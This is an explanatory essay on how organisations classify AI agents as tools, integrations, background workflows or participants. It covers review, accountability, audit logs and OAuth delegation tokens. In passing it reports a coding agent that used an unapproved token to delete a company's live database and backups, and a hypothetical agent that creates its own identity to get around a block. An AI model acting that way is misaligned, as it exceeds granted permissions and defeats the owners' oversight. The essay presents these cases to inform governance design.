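# Tool or participant: how organisations classify AI agents, and what follows for review, accountability and records

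## The question, and an invoice agent as the example

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using other systems to do so. A program that reads a bill, looks up the order in the accounting system, writes to the supplier and schedules the payment is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that only explains how to dispute a bill is not. An organisation that uses an agent has to fit it into its procedures, and office procedures are mostly written for software that people use and for people whose work is checked by other people.

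The organisation has four main options. It can treat the agent as a tool, which a person operates and whose output counts as that person's work. It can treat the agent as an integration, a standing connection that passes data or commands between systems. It can treat the agent as a background workflow, which a schedule or an event starts and which runs with nobody present. Or it can treat the agent as a participant, which appears in the records under its own identity and whose contributions a person can accept, change or reject one at a time. The term "participant" describes only the agent's role in these procedures. It does not imply that the agent is a person or holds a job, and it does not require a firm to give the agent a job title or a place on the organisation chart.

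### The invoice agent

Imagine a firm that receives 400 supplier invoices a day and uses an AI agent to handle them. The agent matches each invoice to a purchase order, the document that commits the firm to buying the goods. It then drafts a short approval memo, and it schedules payments under $5,000 itself. A clerk started the agent, and a manager signs the payment run, the batch of transfers that goes to the bank. One day the agent pays a duplicate invoice of $4,800, so the supplier is paid twice.

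This is an ordinary error that a tired clerk could also make. A duplicate invoice refers to a real order for goods that arrived, so software that compares each invoice with its order, but not with earlier invoices, will let it through. The $4,800 payment was just below the threshold for individual approval, although the manager did sign the run that contained it.

What did her signature amount to? That depends on a distinction between review, accountability and audit, which people easily run together.

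Review means that a person examines a particular piece of work and has the power to change or refuse it. Someone who studies the memo after the money has gone is not reviewing the payment, because they can no longer refuse it. Nor is a manager who could strike any payment from the run but signs after a glance at the total, because she has not examined the individual payments. Her signature was a review of the duplicate only if she looked at it, and she probably did not, because spending two minutes on each of the day's 400 invoices would take her more than thirteen hours.

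Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. A person can have this duty without reviewing anything. If the firm has made the manager answerable for supplier payments, she has to explain the duplicate to her director even if she never saw the invoice. Reviewing work does not always make someone accountable for it, either. A colleague who reads through a memo as a favour may owe nobody an explanation.

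An audit is a later, independent check of whether the organisation applied the controls it claims to have. Suppose the firm's written rule is that the manager inspects every payment above $4,000 before she signs. An auditor who finds no trace of an inspection that day will report a failure, even if every payment was correct. If the rule is instead that she inspects one payment in fifty, and the duplicate was not among them, the firm has lost $4,800 while following its own rule. The auditor can criticise the rule but cannot report that anyone skipped it.

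### One error, four descriptions

The firm will have to write down what went wrong, and what it writes will depend on how it has classified the agent.

| The firm treats the agent as | The error in one sentence | What people ask next |
|---|---|---|
| a tool | The clerk paid a supplier twice while using invoice software. | Did the clerk check the output, and did he know that he had to? |
| an integration | The link between the invoice system and the payment system transmitted a duplicate payment instruction. | Who approved the connection, and what limits did they set on it? |
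| a background workflow | The payment process ran without a step that catches duplicates. | Who designed and tested the process, and who monitors it? |
| a participant | The agent submitted a $4,800 payment that duplicated an earlier one, and nobody rejected it. | Who was supposed to review that payment, and what information did they have? |

Every row describes the same software and the same loss, but the description affects where an investigator looks first: the clerk, the form on which someone approved the connection, the design of the process, or the history of this one payment. It also affects what the firm is then likely to fix. A firm that describes the agent as a tool retrains the clerk, while one that describes it as a workflow adds a duplicate check instead.

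The classification is more than a manner of speaking, because each sentence assumes something about how the firm runs the agent, and that assumption may be false. "The clerk paid a supplier twice" is an odd description if the clerk only started the agent and never saw the invoice. "Nobody rejected it" means little if the firm gave nobody the chance. A classification can therefore be wrong, and there are tests for whether it is. One agent can also have different classifications for different tasks. The invoice agent's memos may wait for someone to read them, while its smaller payments go through without review.

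### Why the choice has become practical

The AI agents that large software companies announced in the autumn of 2026 are harder to classify than a spreadsheet, which does nothing until someone opens it and is clearly used for that person's work. Whoever sets up an agent must decide whose account it uses, what it may do without asking, and whose name its actions are logged under.

OpenAI announced its agents, called Dots, on 29 September in *Introducing dots*. The announcement carries the heading "Dots are an extension of you", and the product fits that description fairly closely. Each user's first dot works on their behalf, from the apps they have connected. It has its own cloud computer and browser, and it keeps looking for useful things to do while the user is away. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that the dot has only read-only tools for this background research,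 so it cannot send messages or change anything in an app while doing it. A dot can also sign in to websites as the user, with saved passwords that OpenAI says it does not expose to the underlying model.

Users set a dot's goals and define what it can do on its own, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), which also describes a separate check before a dot acts. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) explains that users can write Custom Rules that sort actions into those a dot may take independently, those that need approval and those it may not take at all. Changing a password or permanently deleting data requires the user's explicit consent, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*. These are only examples, so a firm whose dots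 handle money would want to know how payments are classified.

In one of OpenAI's own examples, a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he had approved it. "An extension of you" seems a fair description here, because the invoice was his, he had approved it, and the publication would have complained to him if the sum had been wrong. The phrase fits the $4,800 duplicate much less well. If the firm's agent were the clerk's dot, the clerk would answer for a payment he never saw, made under a permission that he or his employer had granted in advance.

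The phrase also affects who hears about a problem. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, imagines an agency of 40 people whose software supplier emails the office manager to say that a contract will renew on 1 November instead of 1 December. The office manager's dot may well spot the email and flag it to the office manager. But the people who need the new date are the operations lead, who had planned to cut licences before the renewal, and the finance lead, who has the cost in December's budget. Reynar's company sells a product designed to fill this gap, so he has a reason to emphasise it, but the point follows from OpenAI's own description. A dot that noticed the duplicate invoice on the clerk's behalf would tell the clerk, and the manager would learn of it if the clerk passed it on.

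OpenAI describes some of its other agents differently. It is piloting specialist dots, each of which a company sets up, in the wording Reynar quotes, with "its own identity, credentials, and access to the systems it needs". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users* reports that OpenAI has begun testing them internally on procurement, customer support, contracting and invoice processing. Once the pilots open to more companies, if not before, the invented firm could therefore buy its invoice agent from OpenAI either as an extension of the clerk or as something with an identity separate from his.

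The firm could also build a workspace agent, a product that OpenAI launched in April and that belongs to a team. OpenAI's accounting staff use one for the month-end close, when a company reconciles its books. According to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), the agent drafts journal entries and reconciliations, and it produces workpapers with the inputs and control totals that a reviewer needs (control totals are sums that show whether anything is missing). A team can require such an agent to ask before a sensitive step such as sending an email, and administrators can inspect every agent's configuration, updates and runs. The product fits either classification, so the firm has to decide whether the agent is a tool, since anyone on the team can call on it, or a background workflow, since it can run on a schedule.

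Google gave more prominence to the agent as a colleague. On 8 October it announced an agent for office work called Gemini. CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* (2026) quotes a post by Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, saying that it can serve "as your personal assistant or as a team member". As a team member, it may work for a group, as a project manager does, or fill a role such as finance analyst. Customers can create what Google calls coworker agents. Each gets its own account in Google's office software, with an email address, a calendar, a drive and an entry in the company directory, according to the Polish outlet Wprost's *Gemini pracuje jak kolega z zespołu. Google pokazuje agenta AI dla firm*. The log records the agent's actions under its own name, not an employee's.

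That last detail would be very useful to the firm with the duplicate payment. The agent's name would be recorded against the $4,800, and nobody would have to work out whether the clerk had been at his keyboard. Before the October launch, Google Cloud had similarly said that companies should give agents their own identity and registry so that they can always trace, monitor and manage them.

CNA's *Google Cloud introduces Gemini agent for work as AI race heats up* reports that a coworker agent has access only to the information that people give it. Wprost adds that a firm can set spending limits, at which the agent stops. A limit on total spending protects better against a runaway agent than against a single duplicate payment that stays within it. Gemini can also create sub-agents to carry out a long task. Google describes these as temporary and as having "their own identity", so a name in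 the log may belong to a sub-agent that no longer exists when the manager asks about it. All this is the seller's account of a product that was still in closed testing when Google announced it.

The two companies differ partly in emphasis. OpenAI has its specialist dots, and Google has Gemini Spark, an assistant that Google says takes action on the user's behalf and asks before high-stakes steps such as sending an email. Customers are not bound by either company's wording. A firm may give an agent a directory entry and still approve it as a process, without reviewing each payment. The directory entry makes it easy to name the agent as the author of a payment, but it doesn't give anyone the time and authority to refuse that payment.

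Microsoft offers the choice through settings that give an agent access to a company's content in one of three ways: on behalf of a user, as an application, or with a user identity of its own. In one of Microsoft's examples of the third, which resembles the invoice agent, employees email purchase requests to an agent's mailbox. The agent consults the finance systems and replies "with approval or escalation from its own identity". Having its own identity is not enough to make an agent a participant, because this agent has a name in the records but acts as a reviewer when it approves a request, rather than submitting work to one.

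A firm that puts off the decision may find that it has agents anyway. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its system for managing them. The figure is the company's own and counts registered agents, which may not all be in daily use. The first question Microsoft draws from it is who owns each agent. When OpenAI launched Dots, it planned only a beta for customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organisations, and their administrators had to switch it on. By 2 December, Dots were on by default for Enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

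## What separates a tool, an integration, a background workflow and a participant

An organisation can classify an agent as a tool, an integration, a background workflow or a participant by asking five questions. Who starts the action? Who chooses its steps? Does a person adopt the output before it takes effect? Does the agent have a stable identity that other people can address? Did the organisation approve a purchase, a connection, a process or a single contribution?

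The four categories are easy to tell apart in older kinds of office work. A spreadsheet is a tool. An accountant decides what to calculate with it and puts the total in a report under her own name, and the firm approved the program once, when it bought it. A feed that copies transactions from the bank into the ledger whenever the bank sends them is an integration, and somebody approved the link between the two systems. A job that emails late payers on the first of the month is a background workflow. It follows steps that its designer fixed, and the firm approved the process. A junior colleague who writes a memo is a participant. His name is on the memo, and his manager can accept it, amend it or send it back.

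| Question | Tool | Integration | Background workflow | Participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the action? | The person using it | One of the connected systems | A schedule or an event | Anyone or anything, including the actor itself |
| Who chooses the steps? | The person, or the software while the person works with it | Whoever configured the connection | Whoever designed the process | The actor, or whoever wrote its rules |
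| Does a person adopt the output before it takes effect? | Yes, as her own work | No | No | Yes, as someone else's work |
| Does the actor have a stable identity that others can address? | No | Only as a connection | Only as a process | Yes |
| What did the organisation approve? | A purchase | A connection | A process | Each contribution |

A tool and a participant both leave the last step to a person, so the third question separates them only if we also ask whose work the output becomes. An accountant who copies a total from her spreadsheet makes it her own work, but the manager who accepts the memo does not become its author. If the memo turns out to be wrong, both the manager and the author can be asked about it.

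The first question is the least useful for telling the categories apart. A person, a clock or an incoming email can start almost any software, and the same agent may respond to all three in one day. The last question is the easiest to check, because approvals usually leave documents. If a firm calls its agent a participant but can produce only a form on which someone approved a process, the agent is a background workflow.

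### Discretion or a place in the record

In the table, a participant can either choose its own steps or follow rules that somebody else wrote. Many people who work on agent security would object, because they see the choice of steps as an agent's defining feature.

A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. Firms approve such accounts once and then leave them alone. Auth0's *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026) explains that this has been tolerable because the code that uses the account is fixed and an auditor can read it. An agent has no fixed sequence of steps to read. A language model picks each step as the agent runs, partly in response to text that may come from strangers. This argument does not depend on who makes it, though Auth0 sells software for managing identities and permissions and gains if firms accept it.

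Auth0 illustrates this with an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026 a coding agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its credentials did not match. It found another access token and used it to delete the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. It had been instructed to do nothing destructive without approval. Whoever approved the routine task had not approved the deletion, and could not have found it by reading the agent's code in advance.

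American audit rules set conditions for relying on an earlier approval. *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditing listed companies, covers fully automated controls, such as a program's check that every invoice matches an order. An auditor who tested such a control last year may rely on it this year without repeating the test. But the auditor must verify that the control has not changed, and the company's wider controls over program changes, access and computer operations must still be working. The auditor can also rely on the earlier test only for a limited time. In one of the standard's examples, a control's designer assumed that a file would contain only positive amounts, and the control stops working when credits appear in the file, even though the program has not changed.

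An invoice agent fits these conditions badly. The standard favours purchased software when changes to the program are unlikely, for instance because the seller does not let customers modify the code. A firm that rents an AI model cannot modify it either, but the seller can, perhaps without the firm noticing. Even if the model stays the same, the agent's steps depend on how the model interprets each supplier's email. The fact that nothing has changed since testing is therefore much weaker evidence about an agent than about a fixed check.

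The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats the difference between AI agents and other software agents as an open question in a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper also asks how a firm can limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

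Under the rival criterion, an actor is a participant because of its place in a shared record, regardless of how it decides what to do. Shi and Gong (2026), in *When Bots Join the Team*, a study of bots in open-source software projects, separate an agent from a tool by two features. An agent acts visibly in the space where the group works, while a tool operates out of sight within one user's work. An agent also has a stable name that others use to refer to it later. Simple bots that follow fixed rules have both features, and Shi and Gong count them as participants. They deliberately studied such bots because any effect these have on how a group organises itself cannot be due to sophisticated reasoning. They describe the implications of their results for more capable agents as conjecture.

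This classification goes back to work by Carlene Lebeuf and colleagues on software bots. According to *User-Like Bots for Cognitive Automation* (2023), Lebeuf's scheme classifies a bot only by what an observer can see, not by how it works inside. This is useful in practice for an organisation, which can easily check whether an agent has a name in its records but may be unable to tell how much the agent decides for itself.

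*Symposium* (Pratt, 2026) takes the idea furthest. It describes a system for groups of scientists who use AI agents, in which the agents are named members of a community and publish data, analyses and arguments to a permanent record. Nobody can alter a published item, so members make corrections by publishing new items. Pratt also distinguishes publishing from authorship. A member that enters a journal article into the record is accountable for how it prepared the entry, but the article keeps its original authors.

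In Pratt's system, the software checks an item's form, but nobody has to accept the item before it becomes part of the record. Other members can ignore it or publish a rebuttal. That works for hypotheses, which do little harm while people argue about them, but it wouldn't work for payments, because the supplier would have the money before anyone published a rebuttal. Besides a place in the record, an office therefore needs somebody who can refuse a contribution before it takes effect.

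An agent can meet either of the two criteria without meeting the other. Discretion is a reason to review each piece of an agent's work. A separate place in the record makes that review possible, since a reviewer needs a distinct contribution to look at and an author to send it back to. A firm ought to worry most about an agent that has wide discretion and no separate place in the record.

### Five hard cases

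| Case | Participant by discretion? | Participant by shared record? | Best classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spell-checker | No | No | Tool |
| A bot that proposes dependency updates | No | Yes | Participant, as long as a person decides on each update |
| A coding agent run from an engineer's terminal | Yes | No | Tool for code that she reads and adopts; nothing fits the commands that run unread |
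| An agent woken every night by a schedule | Yes | Only if it has its own name there | Background workflow or participant, depending on whether its output waits for someone |
| A sub-agent created by another agent | Usually | Rarely | Part of the agent that created it, unless it acts on other systems itself |

A spell-checker is a tool because nobody's records name an author for its suggestions. A letter corrected with it is still the writer's work, including any correction she should have refused. She accepts or rejects the suggestions one by one, just as a manager does with a participant's contributions, so that kind of review doesn't distinguish a tool from a participant.

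Where a tool runs and how it delivers its output can change how people classify it. Erlenhov, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Leitner (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Bots in Software Development*, asked 111 software professionals to rate short descriptions of software from "definitely not a bot" to "definitely a bot". One described a tool in the programmer's editor that suggests improvements to code as she writes it. In another, the same tool went through a company's stored code and submitted its suggestions as proposed changes. Respondents rated the second version as more bot-like, although the suggestions could have been identical.

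Developers disagree about which criterion makes something a bot. Of the 60 survey respondents who had used bots, Erlenhov and colleagues matched 48% mainly with the view that a bot is something one can chat with, 19% with the view that it works on its own, and 13% with the view that it is unusually clever. The rest fitted none of these, and few people fitted a single view neatly. In interviews before the survey, however, people with each of the three views mentioned a human-like identity, such as a name or a picture, as a common mark of a bot. The study predates today's agents, and it records how developers use a word, so it does not establish how a firm should organise its approvals.

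**The dependency bot.** Most programs rely on code that other people maintain, known as dependencies. A bot such as Dependabot detects when a new version of a dependency comes out and proposes a change that adds it to the project. The bot's rules are fixed, so under the discretion criterion a project could approve the bot once and accept whatever it proposes.

There is good reason to look at each update even though the bot has no discretion, because the main risk comes from the new code rather than the bot's steps. The new version contains code that strangers wrote last week, and it may break the project or do something worse. The discretion criterion misses this risk because a completely predictable process can still deliver unpredictable material.

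The record criterion gives the better answer here, with one qualification. Some projects also use bots that automatically merge a proposed change if it meets certain conditions. Shi and Gong count these bots as participants too, since they act under a name in the shared space. But if no person can stop the change before it takes effect, the project has approved a process, which people can identify afterwards by the bot's name.

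An engineer asks a coding agent in her terminal to fix a fault, and the agent reads files, runs tests and edits code. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a classification of AI systems, rates such an agent above an ordinary chatbot, which doesn't qualify as an agent because it answers turn by turn. The coding agent has the richest structure of the examples in its class, so the discretion criterion applies to it in full.

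Yet the agent usually has no name in the records. It runs under the engineer's own account, and NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that this lets the agent impersonate her. If she reads the new code and submits it as hers, calling the agent a tool is fair, even though it chose its own steps. But none of the four classifications accurately describes the commands it ran along the way, which could include a deletion like the one at PocketOS. These commands took effect at once, she may not have seen them, and nobody approved them as a process. The firm can fix this by requiring her approval for risky commands, or by confining the agent to a sealed environment and approving what may happen inside it.

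Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes workflows, in which programmers set the path in advance, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. In *Building effective agents*, a comment on Anthropic's guide, Willison complains that most people who say "agent" assume everyone shares their definition, and he praises the guide for stating one. An agent scheduled to run every night is not a workflow on Anthropic's terms, because the model chooses the steps. It can still be a background workflow in an office's procedures, because the office classifies it by what people approve.

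An agent can run unsupervised without having much to decide. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that can use only a calculator but works through large numbers of sums unsupervised. The paper calls this high autonomy with low agency, where agency depends on what the agent can do. A firm can approve that agent as a process with little concern. If an agent that runs overnight can also write to suppliers and move money, the firm cannot approve its steps in advance because they have not been decided yet. It can instead approve limits, such as which accounts the agent may touch, how much it may spend and what makes it stop.

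Whether an overnight agent was a background workflow or a participant depends more on what it left behind in the morning than on when it started. It was a background workflow if it posted entries in the ledger, and a participant if it queued proposed entries under its own name for an accountant to accept or reject.

An agent with a long task may create sub-agents and give each of them a part. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, which can be another agent. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a specialist agent. The chatbot is then the specialist's user.

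An agent can use another agent's output, but it cannot adopt it in the sense of the third question, because only a person can do that. If an agent's adoption counted, a firm could satisfy any rule about review by having one agent approve another. So a sub-agent that only returns text to its creator is best treated as part of that creator, and whoever reviews the final work reviews both. A sub-agent that itself sends an email or pays an invoice needs its own entry in the record, with a link to the agent that created it. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. An identity that lasts only for the task suits a sub-agent, such as the temporary ones that Gemini creates, but the record has to keep the sub-agent's name after the task ends.

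An imagined case in Dern (2025), *AI Agents*, shows that a stable identity is evidence of participation only if the organisation issued it. A company gives an agent the job of cutting its cloud computing costs and, by mistake, the right to change access permissions. When the agent is blocked, it creates a new machine identity with the access it lacks, finishes the task and leaves the identity in place. People approved only the agent's first identity. Dern was writing for Oasis Security, which sells protection against this problem, and gives no figures to support the case.

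### Classifying the action instead of the agent

In several of these cases the classification changed when the agent did something else, which suggests that it belongs to the action. The invoice agent can fall under all four headings in one morning. It acts as an integration when it fetches purchase orders through a standing connection to the accounting system, and as a tool when it drafts a letter that the clerk rewrites and sends as his own. It acts as a background workflow when it makes small payments, and as a participant when it submits memos to the manager for larger invoices.

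ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* makes the same point with a similar agent. The agent might settle a small discrepancy on its own if the amount is within the finance team's tolerance, but send an unusual case and its supporting records to a person. A change to a supplier's bank details might need a separate check outside the agent's control. A single setting for the whole agent, such as "autonomous" or "human approved", would hide these differences.

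The five questions support this view because nearly all of them are about a particular act, such as who started this payment or whether a person adopted this memo before it took effect. If someone asks the same questions about the agent in general, the answer depends on which act they mean.

One objection to classifying each thing an agent can do separately is the amount of work. A firm with 30 agents that can each do 20 things would have to make 600 classifications, and revisit some of them whenever an agent gained a new tool. Somebody has to maintain the list, and busy staff will not read it. An agent may also find a way of doing something that was never on the list. One label per agent is cruder, but staff can remember it.

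Those who favour classification by action can reply that firms already set permissions this way, or are starting to. Auth0 contrasts general permission to write to the billing system with permission to issue refunds below $50, and it recommends that software check each request when the agent makes it. Booth and colleagues describe a range of actions for one agent, from those that need a person's approval to those it may take on its own. A firm that has such a list need only add a column stating who, if anyone, must accept the result.

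The reply is partly right. Auth0 itself observes that permissions typically cover a whole resource, such as billing, and that few products make finer distinctions easy. NIST's article says that broad permissions tied to a person's role are still a problem, although newer standards let a request specify the action. Many firms would therefore have to build the list that the reply depends on. They could keep it short, because only actions with consequences need an entry. The 20 things an agent can do may require only four entries: pay, promise, delete and disclose.

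Permissions also settle less than the reply suggests, because they determine whether a payment may go through but not whose work the memo is or whether anybody read it.

Another weakness is that a sequence of actions can cause harm even if none of them looks wrong. Suppose the invoice agent receives a bill for $9,000 and pays it in two parts of $4,500. Each payment is under the limit, so a check on single actions would pass both, even though splitting the bill avoids the manager's approval. To catch this, the firm needs limits on the agent's total activity and someone who reviews its behaviour over time. These apply to the agent as a whole, as do its identity and its owner, the named person who answers for its purpose and permissions. The firm can register the agent once, with an owner and overall limits, and classify its few consequential actions separately.

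### A third category, and scales of autonomy

Some writers think none of the familiar categories fits agents. In ITPro's article, Luciana Rousseau, head of client innovation at Morson Group, calls them "delegated computational actors". The article says the usual words mislead because "colleague" implies that the agent has its own judgement and responsibility, while "tool" hides its ability to act across several systems. Auth0 similarly proposes a kind of identity distinct from both human users and traditional service accounts.

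*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of agents that operate people's accounts on online platforms, reaches a similar position by ruling out other categories. Such an agent is not an ordinary user, because it acts through software, or an independent business on the platform, because its authority comes from the account holder. It does more than a data-export tool because it works inside the live account. The paper examines whether account holders may choose an agent to exercise rights they already have, and finds that existing categories of digital rights do not directly answer this.

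A third category is attractive if the only alternatives are colleague and tool, or user and service account, but it is less useful to an organisation that already distinguishes four. "Delegated" correctly describes where an agent's authority comes from, and a register of agents should record that. But the invoice agent is a delegated computational actor whether it drafts the clerk's letter, pays a small invoice or submits a memo to the manager. The term does not indicate whether anyone examines the result before it takes effect, which is what the firm most needs to decide.

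Scales of autonomy rank systems by degree rather than sorting them into categories. Such scales predate AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a firm's own agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. ARC itself measures autonomy using the five levels of Feng and colleagues, each named after the role left to the user.

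| Level | The user's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs consent to a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the logs and can switch the agent off |

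Feng and colleagues argue that the level is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They show how one agent would handle the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, at each of the five levels. At level 3, the agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while at level 4 it picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. They also propose certificates that would cap an agent's level. A developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent's tools or surroundings changed, much as an auditor must retest an automated control after a change.

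The labels need care because authors number and name the levels differently. In one of the scales that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents, the AI is the consultant and contributes only when a person calls on it, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale the user is the consultant and the agent takes the lead. Two managers who agree that they want "the consultant level" could therefore mean nearly opposite things.

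*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates autonomy from permission, so a system can let an agent take part in an action but limit its independence. Its levels, in order, are observing, proposing, acting after approval, acting alone within set limits, and handing limited authority to subordinate agents. These levels suit classification by action well. The invoice agent could be at the second level for a change of bank details, which it may only propose, and at the fourth for a $300 payment, which it may make alone.

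An autonomy level still does not determine whether an agent is a participant. The dependency bot is a participant because it has a name and people can refuse its proposals, yet it belongs near the bottom of most scales. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), for example, level 0 is the equivalent of hard-coding a task. Feng and colleagues' scale measures the involvement of the user who made the request, which in the invoice firm is the clerk who started the agent. He might only watch the logs, which would suggest level 5. The manager reads and decides on every memo the agent submits, but the scale does not count her involvement because she is not the user.

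## Whose action it is

An agent needs a credential, such as a password, key or token, to get into another system, and that credential determines which name goes into the system's records. A firm's policy may describe the invoice agent as a participant, but if the agent signs in with the clerk's password, the payment system will attribute every payment it makes to the clerk. Someone who later searches for the agent's payments will find none under its name.

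### Borrowed login, service account or own identity

The quickest way to get the invoice agent working is for the clerk to give it his own login. NIST wrote in August 2026 that this had quickly become a common pattern. The $4,800 duplicate then leaves a line like this in the payment log:

```
12:42  payment  $4,800.00  user=clerk
```

The clerk could have typed that payment himself. If he says he was at lunch, nobody can confirm it from the log. A dishonest clerk could also make a payment by hand and blame the agent. The log lacks what security specialists call non-repudiation, which means that people cannot credibly deny what they did. NIST gives financial transactions as an example of where non-repudiation is essential.

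A borrowed login also lets the agent do everything the clerk can do, including tasks unrelated to invoices. To stop the agent, the firm has to change the clerk's password, which locks him out too until he gets the new one.

Keeping saved passwords from the model, as OpenAI says it does with dots, protects against theft, because a malicious email cannot trick a model into revealing a password it never had. But it doesn't help with attribution, since the login still appears to the website to come from the user. An agent may also acquire a login that nobody planned to give it. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software, lets an agent ask its user for more information during a task. NIST points out that an agent could use this feature to ask for a password, although the protocol warns against this.

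The firm could use a service account instead. Suppose it already has one called finance-service, which the bank feed and the monthly reminder job share, and it adds the invoice agent:

```
12:42  payment  $4,800.00  user=finance-service
```

This line makes it unlikely that the clerk typed the payment, but any of three programs could have made it, and so could anyone with a copy of the account's key. Programs often sign in with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. The key does not prove identity, as NIST explains, because any person or program that has it can use it, and firms often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A shared account also needs the combined permissions of all its programs. If the firm switches off the account to stop the agent, the bank feed stops too.

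In the remaining arrangement, the agent has an identity of its own and uses it on the clerk's behalf:

```
12:42  payment  $4,800.00  user=clerk  actor=invoice-agent
```

An investigator can now see that the agent made the payment with the clerk's authority. The line does not show whether the clerk knew about this particular payment.

### Impersonation and delegation in a token

The technical vocabulary for these arrangements comes from *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues that is several years older than today's agents. OAuth is the system behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. An authorization server checks who is asking and what they may do, then issues a token, a small and usually signed file. The app presents the token with each request and never receives your password. The standard describes how a program can exchange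 one token for another.

It distinguishes impersonation from delegation. When A impersonates B, A receives all of B's rights within a defined context, where nobody can tell A from B. Under delegation, A keeps its own identity, and everyone involved understands that A is representing B.

If the invoice agent impersonates the clerk, a simplified version of its token looks like this:

```
{
  "sub": "clerk",
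  "aud": "payment-system",
  "scope": "pay-under-5000"
}
```

If the clerk delegates to the agent, the token has one more field:

```
{
  "sub": "clerk",
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "scope": "pay-under-5000",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

The "sub" field identifies the subject, the person whose authority the token carries. The "aud" (audience) field identifies the system that should accept the token, and "scope" limits what its holder may do there. The "act" field identifies the actor. Real tokens also contain an expiry time and the name of the server that issued them.

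Impersonation in this technical sense is safer than lending a password. The authorization server can limit the token to a few minutes or a single use, or to certain actions so that the agent could not change the clerk's password. But the payment log would look the same as if the agent had borrowed his login. The authorization server may have its own record of which program asked for the token, since it normally checks this, and an investigator could try to match the two logs by time. The standard does not require anyone to know that impersonation is happening.

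Delegation takes more setup. The agent has to present two tokens to the authorization server, one for the clerk and one for itself. The clerk's token can include a "may_act" field identifying who may act for him, and the server can use this field to reject other programs. The server's own policy determines whether it then issues a token with both names.

The payment system must also copy both names into its log. An older accounting program that reads only the "sub" field would record the clerk alone, so the firm's records would show impersonation even though its tokens show delegation. The easiest way to check this is to have the agent make a small payment and read the log line.

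### A sub-agent in the token

Suppose the invoice agent creates a sub-agent, payment-helper, to schedule the day's payments. The standard allows for this by nesting one "act" field inside another:

```
{
  "sub": "clerk",
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "scope": "pay-under-5000",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-helper",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and each earlier actor is one level further in. The matching log line would be:

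```
12:42  payment  $4,800.00  user=clerk  actor=payment-helper  via=invoice-agent
```

This record remains useful after payment-helper is gone, but the chain is weaker evidence than it looks. Jones and colleagues call the earlier actors "informational only". Under their standard, a system deciding whether to allow a request may consider only the subject, the other main fields and the current actor. So the firm could not use the nested field to stop helpers created by the invoice agent from paying new suppliers.

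The chain also does not prove that the handovers took place as listed. The steps are not individually protected against tampering. According to *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, an attacker with several genuine tokens could combine their steps into a history that never happened. A signature on the whole token identifies the server that issued it, and anyone who relies on the chain is trusting that server to have recorded the history correctly.

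Even an accurate chain leaves out what each actor asked the next one to do. The clerk may have told the invoice agent to prepare payments for tomorrow, and the agent may have told payment-helper to send them today. The chain would look the same without this misunderstanding. An accurate chain also doesn't guarantee that permissions narrowed along the way. In the example, payment-helper has the same scope that the clerk gave the invoice agent, although scheduling one day's payments should require much less.

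### What standards bodies and directory products offer

NIST asked for help with these problems in February 2026, in the concept paper by Booth and colleagues. The paper proposed a project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds working examples with commercial products. Its questions included how to handle authority when an agent acts on someone's behalf, and how to tie an agent's actions back to a person's authorization. The first phase would cover agents inside organisations, where a firm controls both the agent and the systems it uses. It would leave out agents from untrusted sources, so it would not help the invoice firm identify a supplier's agent that emails it a bill.

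The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In its August post, NIST drew on these responses and argued that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates them. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles on 27 October.

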